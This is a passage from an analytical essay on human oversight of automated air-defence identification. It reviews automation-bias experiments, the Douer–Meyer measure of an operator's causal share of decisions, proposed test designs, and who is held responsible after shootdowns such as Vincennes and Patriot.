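- **Screening:** the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four clues agreed, and asked for help with the rest.

The researchers also calculated how the computer would have done alone. They reported results for the aircraft on which the computer's four clues were split two against two, about a third of the total. The best policy for these aircraft was to follow the clue the computer ignored. The table shows how often each combination of person and computer followed that clue.

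| | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic (6 aircraft at once) | 75% | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| Heavy traffic (15 aircraft at once) | 61% | 71% | 65% | 50% |

In light traffic, the three modes that included a person did about equally well, and all did better than the computer alone. In heavy traffic, performance dropped in the manual and override modes but held up in screening. Screening was clearly better than manual, but the evidence that it was better than override was only suggestive (*p* = 0.074), and override was not measurably better than manual.

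The override column comes closest to measuring how often participants caught the computer's mistakes. With its clues evenly split, the computer could only guess, so about half of its labels were wrong. Participants who never changed a label would have scored 50%. Their scores imply that they corrected about 43% of the wrong labels in light traffic and 29% in heavy traffic, after subtracting any correct labels they changed. They left most of the wrong labels in place even though they knew that the computer could be wrong, had practised for a whole session and earned six cents for each correct identification.

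Manual mode resembles the raw data display, and override is a form of automatic engagement with a person on the loop. So the experiment supports raw data when there are few aircraft and weakens the case for it when there are many. Screening fits Feldman and colleagues' demand that an AI in a weapon indicate when its confidence is low, though it isn't one of their four options. Screening directs the operator's limited attention to the tracks where it can do the most good.

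However, screening helps only with mistakes in cases that the machine can flag as doubtful. For roughly a fifth of the aircraft, three of the computer's four clues pointed one way and the ignored clue pointed the other. The computer would label these without requesting help, and its label would be wrong 58% of the time. Chinnis and colleagues reported no results for these aircraft, which a participant busy answering requests for help may well have had less time to notice. Patriot made this kind of mistake when it classified the Tornado as a missile and showed the crew a definite symbol, with no request for a second opinion.

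The gains were also smaller than they appear in the table, because the best policy did not always give the right answer. In heavy traffic, the share of correct identifications works out to about 61% for screening, 58% for override, 56% for manual and 50% for the computer alone.

### West Point cadets with an AI adviser

Trained military people might be better at this than students. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

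Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they identified partly hidden aircraft in ten more pictures, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After the participant's first answer, an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, called the aircraft friendly or enemy, and the participant could keep or change that answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

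The main analysis covers AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against what they saw.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the wrong answer after wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

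The adjusted figures account for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap, so cadets seem to have followed bad advice less often than the public.

Even so, these percentages probably underestimate how often wrong advice leads someone to abandon a right answer. The 516 cadet trials nearly match the number of easier pictures on which cadets would have had an AI adviser (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they seem to include trials where the participant had already chosen the same wrong answer as the adviser and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If first answers in the test were equally accurate, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and the public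 about 35%. Following an adviser is also a more reasonable mistake for someone who is mostly guessing.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Cadets were counted as rejecting right advice in 44.4% of all trials, but only about half of the advice was right, so they would have rejected almost 90% of the right advice they received. Many of them had probably been right from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer. The study is reasonable evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but it provides little evidence on whether they also fail to use good advice.

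The crew of the Vincennes misread or overlooked correct data before they shot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues also cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but Aegis did not give them one. More trust in the machine would not obviously have prevented the crew's errors.

### Does it help to know how good the adviser is?

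The experiment also varied what participants heard about the adviser. Some descriptions mentioned "extensive testing and training" for the task, while others presented the adviser as still in testing and training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the better-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other. For the public the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, practically the same. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. (The summary tables in the paper give higher overall rates of changed answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the ratio between 8.5 and 4.6 is probably more informative than either number.)

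Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In ordinary life it would be, because tested systems tend to be better. But in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so cadets gained nothing by giving more weight to the tested one. They were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not check.

Similarly, an air-defence crew can't tell from a manufacturer's test results whether its equipment is working properly on a given night. The equipment on Gettysburg was not working properly on the night in question.

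An earlier study with the same task gives a broader picture of who listens to advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The comparison group for the cadets came from this sample. Participants changed their answers after 23% of all advice. The following results are for AI advice:

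- The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most.
- People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, against 18% for those who got every one right.
- Among those with perfect practice scores, about 20% of answers changed after advice from a well-tested AI and 16% after advice from one still in testing.
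- For people who distrusted AI in general, the description of its testing mattered less.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise and fall to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, beginners know enough about AI to be impressed by it but don't yet expect its mistakes. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a short introductory course on AI might make operators worse at catching errors.

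The evidence for a peak in errors is weaker than the sample size suggests. Participants can change an answer to correct a mistake as well as to make one, so a peak in changed answers is not necessarily a peak in errors. There were also few real experts, as only 25 participants got full marks on the two questions about how AI works.

The later study doesn't show why cadets did better. They had more background in AI than the public, but in the statistical model neither that background nor practice accuracy had a significant effect on following wrong advice. Military training could be the reason, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so could the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT and similar tools made AI errors familiar to many people. Civilian students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison.

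Experience in a job does not protect people from bad automation either. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They were also more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they had probably noticed that it made mistakes, even though they evidently did not catch each one.

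### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

A much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found distrust rather than automation bias. It used a replica of a real AI system that helps select targets for strikes. Two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

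*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

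This is important evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests, but it doesn't show whether they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If participants rejected 10% more of the AI's recommendations, they could have rejected its worst ones or a random selection, and only rejecting the worst would be a useful safety check. Similarly, extra information could have helped participants recognise sound recommendations, or it could have made all recommendations more convincing, including the unsound ones.

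The stakes may explain why the Israeli participants cared whether the adviser was human while the cadets hardly did. Even in the cadets' scenario, a wrong answer about the pictures would not have killed anyone. Refusing can feel like the safe choice in a strike with many bystanders, but a ship's crew that believes a missile is approaching may feel the opposite, since refusing could get them killed. The reluctance that Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky found might therefore shrink or disappear in air defence, but their results can't show whether it would.

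### Advice that is wrong half the time

The adviser in the cadet experiment was right only about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field such an inaccurate system, and the error rate probably affects the result. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The cadets saw ten pictures in 12 minutes and the adviser was often obviously wrong, so they had neither the time nor any reason to form a habit of agreeing with it. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row could form that habit.

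In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues ran an experiment on the first failure after participants had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. They distinguished wrong advice from missing advice. In air defence, a false "hostile" label is wrong advice, while a system that should warn of a friendly aircraft but doesn't is a case of missing advice. The cadet experiment could measure only the effect of wrong advice, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

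Answering before seeing the advice may also have protected the cadets. Zhang and colleagues review several experiments in which showing a recommendation only after the user's first decision improved reliance, although users disliked it. Some of the pilots in their study suggested the same arrangement for the cockpit. One compared it to how a captain should hear the first officer's opinion before giving their own. A lock does the reverse, showing the operator "hostile" before they have formed a view.

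Air-defence designers could copy the procedure by hiding the machine's identification until the operator has entered their own. For a distant aircraft, this would add a few seconds and keep the operator's judgment independent of the machine's. Against several missiles at once, the operator would run out of time to enter anything, and the machine's identification would appear too late to be useful.

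Other differences from combat could skew the results in either direction. Cadets faced no consequences for misidentifying a picture, whereas danger might make a real operator more careful or more inclined to fire. The pictures also contained all the available evidence, while a real operator has to decide whether to look at the radar data, ask another ship or check the airline schedule. Most of these experiments tested people working alone, but the crews of both Vincennes and Gettysburg made some of their mistakes in passing information to each other.

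Records from real operations could fill some of these gaps. If a system logged each verdict, each approval or refusal, and what the target turned out to be, an armed force could estimate *c* and *s* for its own crews, at least for targets that somebody later identified. In March, Defense One (2026) reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users or taking steps to keep those users sharp. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the urgency of deployment might explain this.

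### How to test all four options

A fair experiment would give trained crews the same simulated aircraft and the same classifier, with the same mistakes, and change only the display. One group would get locks to approve, another would get alerts when a target might be friendly or civilian, a third would see ranked identities, and a fourth would see only the raw data. All four groups should be able to radio the aircraft, so that the benefit of radioing isn't credited to one display. The groups would also need enough practice to become equally skilled with their own displays.

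The classifier should be right for several hours before its first mistake, and the crews shouldn't know when that will come. The mistakes should include both false hostiles and missed hostiles. Some should contradict the data on the screen, as when an aircraft labelled as an attacking fighter is climbing along an airway. Others should be detectable only with outside knowledge, such as a delayed flight in the airline schedule. A display that helps crews read the data may not help them catch these. The experiment should also include both light and heavy traffic, since the Army's results differed so much between them.

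Crews who see only the data have no verdict to refuse, so *c* and *s* don't apply to them. Testers should compare all four groups on the same aircraft by how many friendly and civilian aircraft each group shot down, how many enemies it let through, and how long it took to decide. They should settle in advance how to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

Finding enough crews is difficult because each one can encounter its first machine error only once. Suppose crews catch that error half the time with one display and three-quarters of the time with another. Testers would need about 58 crews per display, or 232 for all four displays, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Later errors would provide more data, but from crews who had already learned that the system could fail.

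Testers could reduce the number of crews to 116 by first comparing the lock and the raw data display, the two designs that differ most. They could also use single operators, with actors reading scripted reports from the rest of the crew. That would let them test whether an operator sticks to a correct judgment when a trusted colleague repeats the machine's mistake.

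## How much of the decision each design leaves to the operator

An operator can have the power to approve or reject every shot and still have almost no effect on which aircraft the missiles hit. If a machine locks on to 100 aircraft and the operator approves all 100 shots, the result is the same as with automatic engagement. Counting the errors that operators catch doesn't fully measure how much they decide, because an operator could overrule the machine often but catch few of its errors, or overrule it only three times and be right each time.

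Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer (2018), tried to quantify the operator's effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They first distinguish role responsibility from causal responsibility. Role responsibility means the duties that an organisation assigns to an operator, who must account for them to others. Causal responsibility is the operator's actual effect on the outcome. The Patriot crew that took cover in 2003 had a duty to supervise their battery, but they had no effect on what happened when it locked on to an F-16.

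An operator at the controls may still have little influence over the decision to fire. The operator may lack the authority to stop a shot, or may not understand the system well enough to judge it. Even an operator with full authority may find that overruling the machine hardly ever changes the result. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, a later paper by the same two engineers, borrows an extreme example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which a person sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon every time a light comes on. This person approves every shot, but a wire from the light to the weapon would have the same effect.

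### Measuring the operator's share

Let *Y* be the machine's classification of a track, and *Z* whether the system ends up engaging it. Now imagine an outsider who has to guess *Z*. Entropy, written *H*, measures how uncertain that guess is. For an event that happens with probability *p*,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The result is in bits. It is 1 when the event is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. *H*(*Z*) is the outsider's uncertainty before learning anything about a track, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the machine's classification. The operator's share is

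*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The operator's share ranges from 0, when an outsider can predict exactly what will happen from the machine's verdict, to 1, when the verdict doesn't help the outsider predict it at all. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the operator because the verdict can't account for it.

Suppose the machine labels 20% of tracks "hostile". A compliant operator fires on 95% of those tracks and 2% of the others, while a sceptical operator fires on 70% and 10%.

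| | Compliant operator | Sceptical operator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tracks fired on | 20.6% | 22% |
| Uncertainty before learning the verdict | 0.734 bits | 0.760 bits |
| Uncertainty after learning the verdict | 0.170 bits | 0.551 bits |
| Operator's share | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Both operators fire about equally often, but the machine's verdict predicts the compliant operator's shots much better than the sceptical one's. The share is higher than the percentage of verdicts an operator overrules, which is 2.6% for the compliant operator and 14% for the sceptical one. This is because entropy rises steeply as soon as an outcome stops being certain, so even an operator who reverses one verdict in 100 has a share of 0.11. A share of 0.73 can therefore suggest that an operator overrules the machine more often than is the case.

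### Where the four options fall

Automatic engagement without a veto leaves the operator no share of the decision. A lock that needs approval can leave almost any share, depending on how the crew uses it. A compliant operator and a sceptical one could have different shares even with identical consoles.

A ranked list works like a lock if *Y* includes only the top item. But a list with probabilities also shows how far ahead that item is. Suppose "hostile" leads by a wide margin on 60% of the lists it tops, and the sceptical operator fires on all of those but on only a quarter of the close ones. The operator still fires on 70% overall, and at exactly the same aircraft, but an outsider who knows the margin can predict the shots better. The share of the decision left to the operator therefore drops from 0.73 to 0.58. When the machine displays more, its output can account for more of the operator's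 behaviour.

Alerts leave much more to the operator because they are usually silent. If a system issues a "possible friend" alert for 10% of tracks, and the operator never fires on those but fires on 20% of the others, the share is 0.96. A block that nobody could override would give the same 0.96. The formula depends on what happened, so it can't distinguish an operator who chose to hold fire from one who had no choice. (An automated radio call may bring in new evidence, but it leaves the choice of whether to fire with the operator.)

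With raw data, the share is 1 under the simplified formula above, because there is no classification for the outsider to learn. Douer and Meyer's general version also counts the machine's measurements as part of the machine's contribution. Under that version, if an operator read height and speed off the screen and always applied the same rule, anyone with the measurements could predict every shot, and the share would be 0. The operator could raise the share by using information the sensors had not recorded, such as an airline schedule. The simplified version seems closer to what most people mean by deciding, since applying a rule to data is still a judgment. But the general version is fairer to the engineers whose software removes clutter and joins echoes into tracks before the operator sees anything.

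### A better machine leaves less to do

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share of the decision that a perfectly rational operator should have. They assumed that the operator and the machine use different evidence about a target, weigh the two kinds of error the same way, and each have a known sensitivity. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for real targets and for everything else.

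When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%. Beyond triple, it is very close to 0. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40% to 60% when their sensitivity is high and 60% to 80% when it is low. So the share can be low even when the operator has a major role, such as authorising every shot. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

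That conclusion is right about the demand, but a low operator share isn't necessarily a fault. The operator in this calculation defers to the machine because deferring gives the best results, so a rule that forced the share up would make the decisions worse. Giving the operator evidence that the machine lacks is a better way to raise it.

The operator's share also rises when operator and machine weigh errors differently. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, whose share is under 10%. If their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the share rises to between 40% and 50%, because the machine is then applying a somewhat different standard from the operator's.

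The basic model treats approval and veto alike, because the operator's choice determines the outcome either way. This is reasonable if the crew has time to judge every track. Suppose the sceptical operator has time for only half of them, chosen at random. If every shot needs approval, the system doesn't fire on the other half, and the operator's share is 0.83. If the system fires unless the operator objects, it fires on every unexamined track with a "hostile" label, and the share is 0.47.

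Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model doesn't account for time. The 0.83 is strange because the same operator had only 0.73 with enough time to judge everything. When no shot is fired because the operator ran out of time, the formula counts that as the operator's contribution.

### How much people decided, and how much they felt they had

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students. Each student played a quality inspector who had to decide from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. An automated aid classified each item and showed a red or green light. The researchers varied the overlap to make the task hard for half of the students ("weak" inspectors) and easier for the others ("good" inspectors). Every student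 worked with both a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and a good one, which was right 87% of the time. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Inspector | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Good | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

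The model did well except when weak inspectors had a good aid. These inspectors should have left almost all of the decision to the light, but they kept nearly half of it for themselves. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles.

A second experiment with 30 weak inspectors found almost the same share, 0.43. It also tested an aid with the same sensitivity but a very low threshold, which caught nearly every defect and wrongly flagged 65% of the good items. With this aid the measured share was 0.85, compared with a predicted 0.73. An air-defence alert with a very low threshold might similarly leave most of the decision to the crew, even if they are poor at making it.

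How much the students felt they had contributed closely followed their measured share. They seem to have judged this mainly by how good they thought the aid was, and less by what they had done. That could mislead an operator whose equipment has just developed a fault, because someone who still believes the machine is excellent may feel there is little left to decide.

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student worked while the other watched from behind. All the inspectors were weak. With the good aid they had an average share of 0.49, again far above the predicted 0.12. Their average response rates imply that they were right about 81% of the time, which is better than the 69% they could have managed alone but worse than the aid's 87%.

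The watchers noticed less difference between the two aids than the inspectors did. Inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the good one, while watchers rated the inspectors' contribution at 4.2 and 3.1. When asked which aid the inspector had relied on more, the inspectors said it was clearly the good one, but the watchers thought the difference was slight. A commander standing behind a console could likewise overestimate how much the operator is deciding.

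In *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) found something similar when they described faults in a dairy to people who worked there. In one scenario, an alert reported that a container was empty and needed cleaning, although the shift manager had filled it half an hour earlier. The dairy's control room operator thought the operator in the scenario had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility for the losses. Douer and colleagues calculated a causal share of 0, because the automation was so much better than a person that the operator ought to follow it. Managers assigned the operator much more responsibility. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), participants likewise blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash.

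The laboratory results are consistent with each other, but the setting favoured the model. The students found out after every item whether they had been right, so they could learn how good the aid was. An air-defence crew may never learn what an aircraft was. The crew also has more at stake than the students, who were working for points.

### What the share leaves out

The most serious problem is that the share does not depend on whether the operator's changes are correct. An operator who reversed the machine's verdict at random, with a one-in-ten chance on each track, would have a share of 0.57.

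Suppose the machine labels 200 of 1,000 tracks "hostile" and 20 of those labels are wrong. One operator refuses to fire on exactly those 20 tracks, which saves 20 friendly or civilian aircraft. Another refuses 20 of the 200 at random, which on average saves two friendly or civilian aircraft and lets 18 enemies go. If both fire on the other 180 and nothing else, each has a share of 0.14, so a legal or technical standard that set a minimum share would reward them equally.

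The formula also measures how well the machine's verdict predicts the shot, which can differ from how much the verdict influences it. Suppose 20% of tracks are hostile, and the operator and the machine, working separately, are each right 95% of the time. The operator never sees the machine's verdict and makes every decision alone, yet the formula gives the operator a share of only 0.55, because both are usually correct and therefore usually agree. Conversely, an operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have a share of 0.

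Calculating the crew's share also assumes stable conditions. Suppose a battery is under orders not to fire on Monday and in automatic mode on Tuesday, with the same number of tracks each day. The crew decides nothing on either day. If an analyst combines the two days, the machine's "hostile" label leads to a shot half the time, and the crew's share appears to be 0.43. Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share separately for each period of steady behaviour, but a crew under attack may not have a steady period.

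Saad and Meyer (2023) modelled conditions that change during an event in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*. They found that the machine's influence is sensitive to changes in the operator's ability, for example through fatigue, and call the resulting drop in the operator's responsibility a "Responsibility Cliff". An operator could have much less influence on the decision at the end of a long watch than at the start, even with the same screen and orders.

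### One shot instead of an average

After an accident, investigators need to assess one particular shot, which the operator's average share of responsibility doesn't measure. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures to use instead. One is the operator's share of the information behind the decision, calculated from how far the combined estimate lies from the machine's estimate and from the operator's own. The other is how reasonable the action was compared with the best action available on the same information.

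Their worked example is easy to adapt to air defence. Suppose one target in five is hostile, and missing an enemy is twice as bad as firing at a friend. The machine labels a target "hostile", and that label alone would put the probability that the target is hostile at 72%. The operator's own evidence alone would put it at 1%. Together they give 8%. By this measure the operator has supplied 79% of the information, and holding fire is fully reasonable. The target then turns out to be hostile, so the operator overruled a correct label, but holding fire was still the best decision on the evidence.

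Judging a decision by the information the operator had is better than judging it by its result, but it depends on what counts as the operator's information. The air-defence adviser on Vincennes had the airliner's height on a console and didn't look at it. If only what he knew counts, his failure to check may make his advice seem reasonable, but the advice looks much worse if everything on the console counts. Investigators would also need probabilities for each piece of evidence, and nobody has published these for the accidents described here.

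### Data from real crews

Logs for measuring how often crews catch the machine's mistakes could also be used to estimate the average share, if they recorded what was on the screen and when the operator looked at it. Real shots are too rare to provide enough data, so *Z* could instead be the identity the operator assigns to the track. For the compliant operator, 1,000 logged tracks would be enough to estimate the share to within about 0.07.

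Analysts should calculate the operator's share of the decision separately for each person, because pooling makes differences between people look like independent judgment. Putting the average response rates from the paired experiment into the formula gives about 0.62, but the average of the individual shares was 0.49. Busy periods, quiet periods and periods when the equipment was faulty also need separate figures.

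Simulator tests can show whether the machine's label influences crews or they would have made the same decision without it, which logs alone can't show. Testers could show crews the same recorded tracks and choose at random whether the machine labels each one "hostile" or "not hostile". If crews fired on 90% of the tracks with the first label and 15% of the same tracks with the second, the label would determine whether they fired on at least 75% of the tracks. If the two rates were equal, the label would have no overall effect on how often crews fired.

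## Who answers for a wrong identification

After a wrong shot, investigators will probably question the crew first, even if the crew had little influence on the decision. Long before the shot, engineers decided what the software would count as a missile, testers approved the software, and commanders chose its operating mode. Any of them might deserve some of the blame.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on human-AI military teams, considers a person blameworthy if their faulty action was a significant cause of the harm, and if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide (Devitt, 2022). Someone who was misinformed isn't to blame, unless they kept themselves uninformed. The air-defence adviser on Vincennes is a hard case under this test, because colleagues misled him but the aircraft's correct altitude was on his own console.

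Devitt also separates recklessness (foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it) from negligence (failing to consider a probable harm). Both can apply to people who were far from the weapon. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. An official who read those results and did not warn the crews would be closer to reckless than a crew member who believed the symbol on the screen.

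### What followed the four shootdowns

| | Action against individuals | Trials | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | None; superiors dropped a proposed letter of censure | None | Proposals for clearer displays; research on decision aids |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Five officers barred from flying duties for at least three years | One AWACS officer, acquitted | Closer coordination of helicopters and fighters |
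| Patriot, 2003 | No publicly known punishment of the crews | None | New software; Air Force control of every shot |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Investigators found the captain's decision wrong | None publicly known | Aegis repairs and new training |

Admiral Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone on Vincennes. General Crist wanted to give the ship's air-defence coordinator a mild letter of censure, but his superiors overruled him. Captain Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a US military decoration, for his time in command. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

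Families also sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the contractors. Victims of a wrong identification may therefore be unable to sue the manufacturer, and an American court may dismiss a claim over a badly chosen classifier threshold without considering who chose it.

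The Air Force acted much more severely after the Black Hawk shootdown. It charged the F-15 wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide and five members of the AWACS crew with dereliction of duty. The lead pilot received immunity in exchange for testimony. Only one AWACS officer, Captain Jim Wang, went to trial, and a court martial acquitted him in 1995. The Air Force's chief of staff then decided the consequences had been too light and barred five officers, including both F-15 pilots, from flying duties. The US government paid $100,000 to the family of each foreign victim. The American families couldn't sue the government because the Supreme Court's *Feres* doctrine bars claims over deaths that arise from military service.

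In the Patriot cases, official criticism fell largely on the system and its rules. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the self-defence rules for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. These findings spread the blame beyond the operators, but it is unclear whether anyone who wrote the rules or designed the training faced consequences.

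The Gettysburg investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that the combat team had been unable to help the captain understand the situation. This seems fair because it holds the captain accountable for the order without blaming the captain for the IFF fault or the crew's poor cohesion.

Of the four cases, only the Black Hawk shootdown led to a trial. Whether the crews thought they were in danger explains this better than whether a person or a machine made the mistake, though four cases can't settle the question. The F-15 pilots were in no danger and had time to check, while the other three crews believed they were under attack. The F-15 pilots identified the helicopters by eye, but people also made the main errors in the Vincennes case, and nobody was tried for it.

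### Tracing the choice back from the shot

The same mistaken shot can involve different people depending on the design.

| Design | Who chose the threshold | Who could have known of the error | Who could have stopped the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data display | Authors of the rules of engagement; the crew applied them | The crew, if the readings were right | The operator and the captain |
| Ranked recommendations | Engineers, and whoever entered the base rates | The crew, if the list showed its evidence | The operator and the captain |
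| Warning | Engineers and commanders who decided when it should appear | The crew after a warning; maintainers if it failed to appear | The operator, or a block on the weapon |
| Lock | Engineers and officers who set the criteria for "hostile" | Testers beforehand; the crew, if it had time to open the data | The operator, by refusing |
| Automatic engagement | The same people, plus whoever activated the mode | Testers and commanders beforehand | An operator at the controls, during the delay before launch |

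When the system shows raw data, responsibility rests mostly with the crew of the ship or aircraft, although an engineer may still be at fault if the software joined two aircraft into one track or the screen hid an important number. The rules of engagement also limit the captain's judgment. An officer told to treat every unidentified aircraft as hostile has less freedom to decide, even with the raw data on screen.

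An intelligence officer may have changed the order of a ranked list by entering a pessimistic guess about enemy spoofing weeks earlier. Feldman and colleagues propose mentor records, which could help an investigator find that officer but could also draw attention away from the company that trained most of the model.

A warning creates a new way to blame the operator, because firing despite a correct alert looks terrible in an inquiry, even if the previous 20 alerts were false. Whoever set the alert threshold should have to explain the false alarm rate. When a warning fails to appear, investigators should mainly ask whether anyone had told the crew that the equipment was faulty.

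For a lock, the operator's responsibility depends largely on the time between the symbol's appearance and the order to fire. An operator who had a minute, a data page and the authority to refuse can reasonably be asked why they approved. That question is much less reasonable for someone who had eight seconds and had learned in training that the symbol was reliable. Under automatic engagement, the main decision is to switch the mode on, and the officer who does so should answer for the choice of place, time and type of target.

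Setting the threshold also requires a value judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Engineers can estimate how many errors of each kind a setting will cause, but they have no special authority to decide how many friendly aircrew an air force should risk to protect a camp. A named commander ought to approve that ratio.

### Can everyone have an excuse?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could kill people without anyone being fairly responsible, a problem that became known as the responsibility gap. He assumed that a just war requires someone to answer for deaths. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and a machine that learns can act in ways they neither intended nor could predict. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing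 the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The argument applies poorly to Patriot, because people wrote the criteria it used to identify missiles and could have narrowed them. It applies better to a classifier that engineers retrain between flights, because nobody may be able to explain why it labelled a particular aircraft hostile.

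Unpredictable individual errors can still add up to a predictable rate. Suppose tests show that a setting leads to one friendly aircraft being shot down in every 20,000 flights, roughly Patriot's rate in 2003. A commander who activates it for a campaign of 40,000 flights should expect two such losses, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. The commander can't call a loss unforeseeable just because nobody could know which aircraft would be hit. Sparrow could reply that accepting a risk is different from choosing to kill a particular crew. It is, but we already hold people responsible for the risks they impose on others. The responsibility gap is more serious when nobody has measured the rate, but then whoever decided to field the system without measuring it must answer for that decision.

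In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having little control over what it did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had reduced the car's sensitivity because frequent false alarms distracted drivers. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given one person a monitoring job that decades of research show people do badly. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment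 in 2023.

Devitt calls military people in this situation "cooked apples", meaning conscientious people whose organisation has put them in an untenable position. They differ from "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Cooked apples may take unfair blame from others or blame themselves. Self-blame matters even without a court case, because people who take part in something they believe was wrong can suffer lasting psychological harm, which psychologists call moral injury.

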